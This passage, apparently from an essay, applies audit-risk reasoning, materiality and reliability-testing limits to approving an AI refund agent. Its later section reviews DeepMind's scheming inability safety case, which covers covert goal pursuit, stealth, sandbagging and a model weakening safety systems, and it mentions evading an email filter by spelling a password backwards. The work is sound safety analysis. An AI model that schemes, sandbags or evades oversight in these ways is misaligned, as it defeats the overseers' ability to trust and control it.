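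Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share some errors, even when the assessor doesn't know the right answers. The assessor asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "this refund is within policy" and "this refund is not within policy". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The method gives only a minimum for shared errors, because when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look the same as if both were right.

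### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading the independence of an AI audit from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor and the agent share, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even if a regulator appoints the auditor, the audit gets a 0 if the auditor runs the agent's model or relies on the agent's account of its actions.

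They illustrate the scheme with an internal audit team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's ordinary logs. They calculate that this audit catches and reports 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed, counting only the types that such logs can reveal. It catches none of the types that require tamper-evident logs.

The 5.9% is an estimate based on assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses are shared and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. When they varied these assumptions, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. Their comparison of two ways to spend an audit budget is more useful, because it shows that hiring an outsider is a poor substitute for using a different kind of check. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family catches and reports 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding.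 An internal team with different models, fixed software checks and tamper-proof records catches and reports 31% to 52%, depending on how much the different models' errors overlap.

They also estimate from the nine-judge panel that up to 46% of a reviewer's misses could be blind spots that every similar reviewer shares, close to the half in the earlier example. This is an upper limit because correlations between pairs of judges can't distinguish faults that every judge misses from faults that are merely hard to catch. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, the same correlation could mean that all nine miss the same 4.6% of faults, or only 0.9%.

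All these measurements come from questions, claims and forecasts, so the overlap may be different for refund fraud. Removing every shared component also doesn't guarantee independence. In an experiment on conventional software, cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The retailer can reduce the overlap with little work by having a person compare a sample of the agent's log with the bank's record of payments, which the agent can't edit.

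### The chance that an approved agent is unsafe

The second objection is that even when every factor is correct, multiplying them can understate the share of approved agents that are unsafe. Suppose that 90% of agents like this one would cause a material failure despite their safeguards, and that the tests miss 5% of those unsafe agents. Audit risk is 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%. Of 1,000 such agents, 900 are unsafe and 45 of these pass. If all 100 safe agents pass too, the retailer approves 145 agents, and 31% of them are unsafe.

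The 4.5% is a share of all the agents tested, including those that failed, while the 31% is a share of those that passed. Bayes' theorem gives the second figure. Let π be the probability before testing that the agent is unsafe, which is inherent risk times control risk. Let β be the detection risk and s the chance that a safe agent passes. Then:

P(unsafe | pass) = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)s)

The share of approved agents that are unsafe equals audit risk divided by the chance that an agent passes at all. This share can rise even when audit risk falls. If π rises from 50% to 90% while better tests cut β from 5% to 2%, audit risk falls from 2.5% to 1.8%, but the share of approved agents that are unsafe rises from 4.8% to 15%.

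The manager who signs the grant needs the second figure, 31%, because the decision concerns an agent that has already passed. This figure is also the p in the rule that compares benefit with loss. Under that rule, the refund agent could be approved at a risk of up to 25%. At 31%, approval would lose about $22,000 on average, but using 4.5% by mistake would predict an average gain of about $74,000. Audit risk is more useful to someone who runs a testing programme and wants to know how many unsafe agents will pass.

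Leslie made this criticism of the American formula in 1984. In one of his examples, the chance of material error before the audit is 90%. Multiplying the three risks gives 2.7%, but the chance of material error after a clean audit is 21%. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, adds that nobody can interpret a pass without knowing how often the test rejects sound accounts. Leslie's formula assumed that it never does, an assumption Kinney had corrected in his reply.

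That correction can be large for agents. An agent with a 0.1% error rate has only a 55% chance of passing the 598-trial test, which allows no failures. The table shows the result for a detection risk of 5%.

| Chance that the agent is unsafe before testing | Audit risk | Chance that it is unsafe after a pass, if all safe agents pass | The same, if 55% of safe agents pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
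| 50% | 2.5% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 31% | 45% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows that a risk of 100% can mean two things. In planning, setting control risk at 100% means only that the assessor doesn't rely on untested safeguards. But if inherent risk and control risk are both literally 100%, the agent is certainly unsafe, and a clean sample can only be luck. The assessor therefore needs a realistic estimate for the final decision, even after using cautious ones to plan the sample.

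A high starting risk also requires more testing. If there is a 90% chance that the agent is unsafe, 577 clean trials reduce audit risk to 5%. Reducing the chance that an approved agent is unsafe to 5% takes 1,026 clean trials, even if every safe agent passes. Kinney doubted that auditors who expect a material error would run such a test. They would more likely estimate the size of the error so that the company could correct it. Similarly, a retailer that thinks its agent is probably unsafe should fix it before testing it for approval.

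### When the simple model is good enough

Defenders of the model see it as a planning aid. Kinney accepted many of Leslie's criticisms but pointed out that the formula shows which factors matter and whether each calls for more or less testing. He had never heard critics say that they avoided it because they wanted larger samples. The formula also makes people's judgements explicit. A finance director who thinks a control risk of 50% is too low can challenge that number more easily than a general statement that the safeguards are good. Cushing and Loebbecke thought that cautious ratings could offset much of the model's error, though they would have used it only for planning.

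Caution answers the second objection well when the agent is more likely safe than not. An assessor can set inherent and control risk at 100% and choose a sample with a 5% detection risk. If every safe agent passes, an approved agent then has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe, as long as the realistic starting risk is below about 51%. If only 55% of safe agents pass, the starting risk must be below about 37% for the same result.

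Caution helps much less with shared blind spots. Under the original plan for the refund agent, with a starting risk of 50% and a detection risk of 10%, the chance that the agent is unsafe after a pass is 9%, again assuming that safe agents always pass. That is well below the 25% limit, so moderate errors in the ratings wouldn't change the decision. But if the assessor can't recognise fake damage photos, the chance is 39% and the retailer should refuse the grant. Planning with a control risk of 100% would increase the sample from 460 to 598 trials but lower the chance only from 39% to 38%. Inspecting the returned goods could bring it back to 9%, if the assessor can then recognise false damage claims as reliably as other errors.

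## Where materiality fails for rare, catastrophic harm

The calculations so far treat all material failures alike, whether they cost the retailer $75,000 or everything it has. This works for ordinary refund errors, because the losses stay within a fairly narrow range, but not for the bulk payment run that the agent's credentials still permit.

Suppose the payment provider offers no narrower credentials, and a faulty run would send $40 million to the wrong accounts, which would ruin the retailer. The engineers' best guess is once in 1,000 years, which makes the average loss $40,000 a year. The retailer already tolerates $25,000 a month in ordinary errors, or $300,000 a year. Judged by average loss, cutting those errors by a seventh would be worth more than removing the risk of ruin.

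But $40,000 is an average. The bulk run will cost nothing in almost every year and $40 million in one, which will put the retailer out of business. Ordinary errors at the tolerated rate would take 133 years to cost as much, and the retailer could stay in business throughout. The bulk run is a tail risk, the risk of a rare event so severe that it can outweigh all the others.

The owners might accept a 0.1% yearly chance of ruin, since many businesses run larger risks. But they can't decide that if the assessor reports only the average loss. They would also want to know whether the engineers' guess is right. By the rule of three, showing at 95% confidence that the fault happens less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of clean operation. One clean year shows only that it happens less than three times a year. If the true rate were once in 100 years, the average loss would be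 $400,000 a year, more than the loss from all the tolerated errors. The agent would still have a 99% chance of a clean first year.

### How misstatements differ from catastrophic harm

A money threshold suits misstatements because they are usually amounts of money, can be added together, have a known maximum and can be corrected. Fewer of these conditions hold as failures get worse. The last column of the table covers an agent that sends control commands to a chemical plant.

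| | Misstated refund total | Wrong refund | Faulty bulk run | Chemical accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm an amount of money? | Yes | Mostly | Partly: staff also lose their jobs | No: people die |
| Can it be added to other errors? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the total hides the ruin | Only by putting a price on lives |
| Does it have a known maximum? | Yes, if the total is too high: the recorded amount | The payment, up to $200 | The money the agent can reach | No clear one |
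| Can anyone correct it? | Yes, by restating the accounts | Often | Probably not in time | No |

The calculation depends most on knowing the maximum loss from each error. After 598 clean trials, up to 0.5% of the money could still have been paid out wrongly. A wrong refund can't lose more than the amount paid, so the possible loss is 0.5% of $5 million, or $25,000 a month. Suppose instead that any of the agent's 100,000 monthly actions could lose $40 million if it went wrong. A clean sample of 598 actions still allows for 500 wrong ones a month, so it shows only that the expected loss is below $20 billion a month. Everyone would expect a far smaller loss because of what they already know about the system, and the sample adds almost nothing to that knowledge.

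Auditors also have a ledger that records the size of each transaction, so they can examine all the large ones and sample the rest. An agent's log doesn't record how much harm each action could have done. A command that deletes a temporary file and one that deletes the customer database may each take up one line.

When governments compare safety regulations, they put a price on deaths, which makes it possible to add them up. Those prices are for small changes in risk spread over many people, so they are a poor guide to whether a company may expose a particular town to a chemical leak to save on wages.

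Correction matters because it lets people learn from a failure. When a company restates its accounts, investors who traded on the wrong figures may already have lost money, but the company can repair the control that failed. But if the first faulty bulk run bankrupts the retailer, the retailer can't use what it learned to prevent another.

### How accounting treats remote events

The bulk run would not appear in the retailer's financial statements either. Accountants sort uncertain payments, such as the possible cost of losing a lawsuit, by how likely they are. The International Accounting Standards Board's (IASB's) *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37) sets the rules used in much of the world. The American rules, ASC 450, go back to a 1975 standard that the PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975) excerpts.

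| Chance of a loss | IAS 37 | ASC 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Record it in the accounts; "probable" means more likely than not | Record it in the accounts; "probable" means likely |
| Less than probable but more than remote | Describe it in the notes | Describe it in the notes |
| Remote | No disclosure required | No disclosure required; "remote" means the chance is slight |

Under both sets of rules, a company records a probable loss only if it can estimate the amount, and otherwise describes it in the notes. Neither set gives a percentage for "remote". *Contingent Assets and Contingent Liabilities (IAS 37)*, a guide for practitioners from IFRScommunity, puts it at 5% to 10%. On that reading, a company could leave out a $40 million claim with a 5% chance of success, although its expected cost is $2 million. The Supreme Court's test in *Basic v. Levinson* balances probability against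 magnitude, but these accounting rules let a company leave out a loss of any size if it is unlikely enough.

In 2010 the American rule-makers proposed to change this. Investors had complained about getting too little information, too late, according to Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies*. The proposal would have required companies to disclose some remote losses if the impact could be severe, but only where somebody had already made a claim. The board dropped the project in 2012. Companies still have to disclose contingent liabilities only if the chance of a loss is more than remote, according to Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees*. The IASB was still discussing amendments to IAS 37 on November 18, 2026. EFRAG, which advises the European Union on accounting standards, reports in *Provisions* that the amendments concern the definition of a liability, the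 costs to include and the discount rate. Its list does not include the exemption for remote losses.

Even without that exemption, the bulk payment run would stay out of the accounts, however likely it was, because it hasn't happened yet. Under IAS 37, a liability has to arise from a past event, since financial statements describe a company's position at the end of a period, not its possible future position. The test under the American standard is similarly whether a loss may already have been incurred.

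These limits are reasonable, because notes that listed every conceivable disaster would be useless. The rules also handle small chances sensibly when they apply to many items. In an example from IAS 37, a company sells goods under warranty. Repairs would cost 1 million if every product had a minor defect and 4 million if every product had a major one. The company expects minor defects in 20% of its products and major ones in 5%, so it records an expected cost of 400,000, even though any single product will probably need no repair.

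Ordinary refund errors are like those warranties. With 100,000 refunds a month, their total cost should be close to its expected value. For a single obligation, IAS 37 allows a company to start from the most likely outcome, then adjust it if the other possible outcomes are mostly higher or mostly lower. The most likely cost of the bulk run in any year is zero.

### Heavy tails

The bulk run is a single severe event of known size. In practice an agent can cause harm of many sizes, and the assessor has to judge from past incidents how bad the next one could be. This is much harder when the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

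Adult height has a light tail, so the tallest person in a group of 100 accounts for little more than 1% of the group's total height. Wealth has a heavy tail, and one billionaire can own more than the other 99 people together. A sample average is therefore a good guide to average height but a bad guide to average wealth.

The Pareto distribution is the standard model of a heavy tail. If m is the smallest possible harm, the chance that an incident causes harm greater than x is:

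P(harm > x) = (m / x)^α

A lower exponent α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.1, incidents above $1 million are about a thirteenth as common as incidents above $100,000, but they are ten times as large, so each tenfold step up in size adds about 79% as much expected harm as the step below it. Total expected harm therefore keeps growing as we include incidents far larger than any on record.

The worst fraction q of incidents accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of all expected harm, as long as the exponent α is above 1. The table shows this share for several values of α.

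| Exponent α | Average harm, as a multiple of the smallest | Share from the worst 1% of incidents | Share from the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 53% |

If the exponent is 1 or below, the average is infinite, and the sample average tends to keep growing as the sample grows.

Suppose an assessor has records of 100 incidents from a distribution with an exponent of 1.1. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the records include none of the worst 1% of incidents, which account for two-thirds of the expected harm. If the smallest incident costs $1,000, the true average is $11,000, but an assessor whose records include none of the worst 1% would, on average, calculate about $3,800 and see nothing in the records to suggest that the figure was too low.

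Collecting more incidents helps only slowly. With 299 of them, the assessor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the worst 1%. But harm is just as concentrated within that group, where the worst 1% of incidents account for two-thirds of the harm.

The exponent of 1.1 is an illustration, and the exponent for an agent's failures could be higher. Real losses are also limited, and if the retailer can't lose more than $40 million in one incident, the share of losses from the worst 1% of incidents falls from 66% to about 50%. That is still far too much to estimate from a sample that probably contains at most one such incident. The limit applies only to the retailer's own losses, and harm to other people may far exceed it.

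### The limits of testing

Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and a single failure would be too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

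Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, called a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in ten million hours. The retailer's target of once in 1,000 years is about once in 8.8 million hours, just short of that level.

Fixing faults as they appear improves a system but doesn't solve the problem of proving it reliable enough. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six programs and extended the trend to the point where each program would be reliable enough. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

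*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of one command-and-control system, the average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold, but total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

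They also calculate that, for someone who knows nothing else about the system, a period without failures implies an even chance that the next period of the same length will have none either. After a year without failures, the retailer therefore has a 50% chance of another failure-free year. The chance of no failures is as high as 95% only for about the next 19 days.

An assessor usually knows something about the system beyond its test results, and that knowledge can justify more confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini show that nearly all the confidence then has to come from that knowledge. If someone needs a typical time to failure of a million hours and will test for only 1,000, they must practically believe the system will typically last a million hours before they start testing.

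A developer's good record with other systems doesn't justify such a belief. Suppose a company's method has produced ten systems that all met their requirement. If we start with no knowledge of the method, the chance that the eleventh will meet its requirement is 11 in 12. This leaves about an 8% chance that it won't, even if the eleventh system is similar to the others.

Self-driving cars show that safety is harder to demonstrate for rarer harms. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. If the cars are about as safe as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years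 for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A company can therefore have good evidence about minor crashes and almost none about fatal ones.

#### Faster tests and multiplied safeguards

There are two tempting ways round these limits, and the first is simulation. Butler and Finelli found that ultra-reliability can be tested in a system that receives inputs slowly in real life but can process them quickly in a test. If the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days.

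The refund agent is harder to simulate for long enough. It handles 1.2 million complaints a year, so 3,000 years of work means 3.6 billion simulated complaints. At one cent each, the simulation would cost $36 million, nearly as much as the loss it is supposed to rule out. At one minute each, 10,000 copies of the agent running in parallel could finish in about 250 days.

Even a retailer that could afford this would not have observed 3,000 years. Ten thousand copies running from January to September 2027 would never encounter a fault that appears only on February 29. The simulated complaints would also have to include whatever might trigger a bulk run, at its real frequency, which nobody knows. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made far more testing possible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation,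 and the program that judges its results, can be trusted.

The other way is to combine safeguards and multiply their miss rates, but this fails if the safeguards tend to miss the same cases. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even safeguards built by separate teams tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Measuring directly how often they fail together means waiting for joint failures, which takes as much testing as the original problem.

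#### The example of aviation

Levy and Perl are more optimistic about numerical limits. They argue that aviation's requirement of no more than one failure in a billion hours shows that verifiable thresholds are possible for very complex systems. They add that no recorded airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178.

That impressive record comes from decades of flying and was not available when regulators approved the first aircraft. Regulators also did not establish the one-in-a-billion figure for software by testing. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the requirement explicitly excluded software faults. They thought the standard of the time required a very low failure probability but accepted a different, insufficient kind of evidence because nobody could prove that probability. They acknowledged that some people called this description a caricature.

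Aviation therefore shows that careful engineering can produce very reliable software, but it doesn't show that anyone can measure such reliability in advance. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single fixed limit on what testing can show. A few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system are easier to assess than an air traffic control network. An AI agent that reads free text from strangers is at the difficult end of that range.

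### Many copies of one agent

The engineers' estimate is for one retailer. If 1,000 retailers run similar agents and the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance each year that at least one is ruined, although each can truthfully call its own risk remote. Aviation's limit takes large fleets into account. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

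Copies of one agent are unlikely to fail independently, because they share a model and often receive the same updates. Suppose 5,000 shops use the same refund agent, and each has a 1% monthly chance of a fault that costs it $40,000. Each shop's materiality threshold is $50,000, so none would consider the fault material.

| | Each shop has its own fault | All shops share one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average total loss per month | $2 million | $2 million |
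| Shops affected in a typical month | About 50 | None |
| Total loss in the worst month out of 100 | About $2.7 million | $200 million |

The averages are the same, but the shared fault would hit every shop at once. Their bank and payment provider would have to handle 5,000 sets of disputed payments in the same week, and customers would have few unaffected shops to buy from.

Auditors add up small errors across one company's accounts, but nobody does this across 5,000 unrelated shops. Each shop's assessor could correctly report that the loss is immaterial to that shop. The platform that supplies the agent is better placed to see the total, but its accounts may show no loss if its contracts make the shops bear losses from wrong payments.

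### Harm that investors don't bear

A loss can also be immaterial to a company because other people suffer it. Materiality in American law depends on what matters to investors, so harm to the public counts only if it eventually costs the company money, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with AI. Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks in their filings. The study collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm and 18,229 filings from 328 of the companies involved. For 1,901 incidents, it had filings from both before and after the incident. It sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had disclosed the type that matched the incident.

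In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned that type of risk in its filings. It did not mention the type of risk behind another incident that month, in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

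The gap also appears within individual companies, so differences in how careful companies are don't fully explain it. Before the incidents happened, Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. Microsoft's figures were 60% and none. Overall, the share of incidents whose risk had not been disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies failed to disclose the risk for 96% of the social system harms since the start of 2024.

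A company's size also affects what it considers material, though an incident doesn't harm people any less because the company is large. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such large companies. A common starting point for materiality is 5% of income, so a company that earns $10 billion a year could treat a $500 million error as immaterial.

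These figures rely mostly on incidents reported in the news, and they leave out private companies such as OpenAI. AI models did most of the sorting, though they agreed closely with a human on samples of 100. A vague sentence about AI risk could count as disclosure, so the true coverage is probably lower than half. The study doesn't measure what each incident cost the company, so it can't show whether companies failed to disclose material risks or correctly judged them immaterial. Either way, materiality to investors is a poor guide to harm suffered by the public.

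Allmendinger and colleagues favour adding "impact materiality", which covers harm to other people whether or not it costs the company anything. They also want authorities to fine companies for such harm, so that it becomes a financial risk. Fines should work for harms a company can afford to pay for, but they work less well for catastrophes. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a fine that would bankrupt it adds little deterrence if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway.

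### How far auditing's other rules reach

Auditors could fairly object that they have never relied on a money threshold alone. An assessor who followed the SEC staff's guidance and the Supreme Court's balancing test would report the bulk run separately, which avoids the misleading average. But balancing probability against magnitude requires an estimate of the probability, and testing can't provide one for an event this rare.

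Auditors also examine every item that is too important to leave to sampling. This works well for things that already exist. If the retailer pays its suppliers in bulk, an assessor can check every bank account on the list before the next run. But an assessor cannot check complaints the agent has not yet received, and if the agent has never started a bulk run, there are no runs to examine.

The rules on fraud would help with an agent that hides its actions or an employee who misuses it. But a software update could cause a faulty bulk run without any dishonesty, and with no earlier sign for a suspicious auditor to find.

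Newer guidance on reporting sustainability risks comes closest to dealing with tail risk. Altiorem's *Sustainability-related risks and opportunities and the disclosure of material information* summarises this guidance, under which information about unlikely but high-impact events may be material, particularly when several risks are considered together. This would cover the bulk run, and perhaps a fault shared by many copies of an agent used within one company. But the test is still whether the information could influence investors and lenders. The guidance also requires a company only to describe the risk, not to show that it is small. After following all these rules, the retailer's assessor would have a clear warning about the bulk run in the report, but still only the engineers' guess about how often it would happen.

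## What to demand when the worst case cannot be tested

Testing can't show how rare a faulty bulk run would be, so the manager has to demand other protections before signing. The table lists them in order of preference, starting with the one whose evidence is easiest to check. Refusal comes last because it gives up the whole benefit of the grant, not because it protects least.

| What to demand | Evidence it needs | How it fails |
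|---|---|---|
| A limit on the worst case | Tests of the limit and a review of its design | Someone raises or bypasses it, or the harm has no amount to cap |
| An argument that the agent lacks the ability | Failed attempts under conditions that favour success | The agent hid its ability, or the next model has it |
| A safety case | Design, tests, operating record and working procedures | The authors overlook a route to harm |
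| Attention to the severest harms first, and every reasonable precaution | A list of harms and the cost of each precaution | The risk that remains may still be too high |
| Refusal | A credible route to a harm that nobody could accept | It has costs of its own, and people can imagine a catastrophe for anything |

### Limiting the worst case by design

The payment provider won't issue narrower credentials, but the retailer can move the existing ones from the agent to a small program called a gateway. The agent sends the gateway an order number and an amount, and the gateway makes a single payment of up to $200. The gateway has no command for a bulk run, and it stops making payments when the day's total reaches $250,000. The agent pays about $167,000 on an average day, so the cap leaves room for busy ones.

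This replaces an untestable claim about the agent with one an assessor can check within days: the gateway pays no more than $250,000 a day, whatever the agent requests. If the gateway works, the largest possible daily loss falls from $40 million to $250,000, even if a fraudster fully controls the agent.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for deciding what an AI system may do, also requires limits that don't depend on the model's output. Srivastava rates safeguards on four levels: the safeguard exists, someone has reviewed its design, tests have measured how well it works, and an independent party has verified the results. For a severe or irreversible harm, a safeguard gets no credit below the third level, and Srivastava expects the fourth. Nobody has yet tested whether the proposed framework leads to better decisions.

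The number of tests matters less here than it did for refunds. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) explains that hardware parts fail at random, so engineers can measure their failure rates, while software fails systematically because of its design. One of Khlaaf's examples is a race condition, in which two processes wrongly use the same data at the same time. If two refunds reach the gateway together, each may read the day's total before the other adds to it, so both go through. A million payments sent one at a time would never reveal this fault. The assessor should read the code, then send payments simultaneously, around midnight, and just after a restart, which might reset the total to zero.

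Even a cap that works leaves a substantial risk. A loss of $250,000 is five times what the retailer considers material for a month, and if nobody noticed a fault during the three-month grant, the gateway could pay out $23 million. The maximum loss is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days a fault goes unnoticed, so someone has to compare payments with claims every day. A fraudster could also use up the cap by noon and leave honest customers waiting until the next morning. If that happens often, managers will want to raise the cap.

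Limiting the agent to a small share of customers is a weaker precaution than it seems. Srivastava points out that a percentage limits how much work the agent does but doesn't prevent it from causing the harm. An agent that handles 5% of complaints with the old credentials can still start a $40 million bulk run.

Where the retailer can't make a loss small, it may be able to make it reversible. Srivastava sorts actions into those with no outside effect, those the system can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. A company then decides how hard to reverse an action must be before a person has to approve it. If the gateway holds each refund for 24 hours, the retailer can cancel a mistaken payment instead of asking the recipient to return the money. Customers wait a day longer, and the delay helps only if someone checks the payments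 during it.

#### Why leaked secrets resist such limits

A cap on payments works because the harm grows with the amount. But the agent also emails thousands of customers a day, and one line in one email could leak the password to the retailer's payroll system. The harm would depend on who reads the password and what they do with it, perhaps months later, and nobody can take back every copy. The retailer can't cut off the agent's email because writing to customers is part of the agent's job. A filter on outgoing messages may catch the password, but not if a fraudster has told the agent to spell it backwards.

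Limiting how much data an agent can open helps prevent large leaks. If the agent can open only the file of the customer who is complaining, it can't send out the whole customer list at once. The limit does little to protect a customer who has moved to escape a violent partner, for whom one leaked address is the worst case.

The most reliable protection is again to keep secrets out of the agent's reach. If the agent needs a password, the retailer can give it one that expires within an hour. But the retailer can't change customers' addresses or dates of birth, so it has to rely partly on the agent's behavior to protect personal information.

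### Arguing that the agent lacks the ability

If the retailer can't build a gateway, it might argue that the agent can't start a bulk run. Suppose a run requires a payment file in an obscure format. Testers could give the agent the manual, plenty of time and direct instructions to produce a valid file. If it fails every time, it is unlikely to produce one by accident.

In 2025, Google DeepMind made an argument of this kind about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that it lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, to cause such harm. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. This approach avoids having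 to show that the model has the right goals, which is harder.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined this argument, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind and set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people defending their own work. They praised the argument's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish its tests, but found that the argument left several essential things undefined.

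| What was unclear | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Severe harm | Without a scale, nobody can tell which incidents would disprove the claim |
| The system | It could be the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards |
| Internal deployment | It could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Chrome |
| The kinds of harm covered | The argument may or may not include mistakes, or people misusing a scheming model |
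| The decision | DeepMind may have used the argument to approve the model's deployment or only as research |
| What would end its validity | Nobody knows which new behaviour should lead DeepMind to withdraw the claim |

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. In other work, DeepMind had described it as significant harm to humanity and left society to decide what counts. The reviewers replied that DeepMind has to specify the scale it means until society agrees on what counts.

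The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In both cases one bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth.

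The Knight Capital loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's argument concerns a model that causes harm on purpose. Still, if one accepted change can do that much damage, a scheming model might need to deceive its overseers only once.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The reviewers concluded that the argument had important gaps for a decision with such serious consequences, and that these gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing unique to DeepMind. They held the argument to the standard for a deployment decision without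 knowing whether DeepMind had based one on it, so some of the gaps may be normal for a research paper.

Even a sound inability argument stops holding once models gain the missing ability. Developers work hard to improve their models, and the reviewers note that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful. DeepMind tests at regular intervals and assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, no model developed before the next test will reach the critical level. That assumption depends on how fast models improve. An argument that OpenAI's models couldn't take over AISI's hardened test network would have been right for GPT-5.6 Sol but wrong for GPT-6 Astra.

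A model can also contribute to a catastrophe that it couldn't cause alone, which an argument about one model's abilities doesn't cover. The reviewers describe how today's model might weaken a company's safety systems, either on purpose or because staff rely on it too much, and a more capable successor might then exploit the weakness.

For the retailer, a missing permission is therefore better evidence than a missing skill. The retailer can control whether anyone grants the permission, but the model provider's next update may add the skill.

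### Building a safety case

The reviewers' third criticism was that DeepMind had relied only on tests of the model. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, a safety case also needs evidence about how people designed the system and how the organisation runs it. The British defence standard quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires the safety argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given operating environment.

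The first step is to specify the environment. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks without defining the conditions under which it should work. The retailer defined these conditions in its testable claim. Its safety case for large losses might then look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach money only through the gateway | A list of every account and credential | An old test account still works |
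| The gateway pays no more than $250,000 a day | Code review and simultaneous payments | The total resets after a restart |
| Nobody can raise the cap alone | An attempt to change it with one person's login | Two managers share a password |
| Staff would notice a fault within a day | An unannounced drill | Nobody compares the payments on Sundays |

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters. The review of DeepMind's argument used a method called Assurance 2.0, which aims for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. The assessor lists every defeater and either answers it with evidence or records it as a remaining risk, with a reason for accepting it. DeepMind had listed several defeaters but had not estimated how serious they were or explained why it could accept them.

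This method can't reveal a defeater that nobody thought of. Outsiders help, particularly if they write down their own list of routes to harm before reading the company's, as the reviewers recommend. The reviewers also warn against treating a safety case as a document to file. A company that makes its decision first and then hires someone to write a persuasive case will probably get one, even if the system is unsafe.

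#### What a prior belief adds to a clean record

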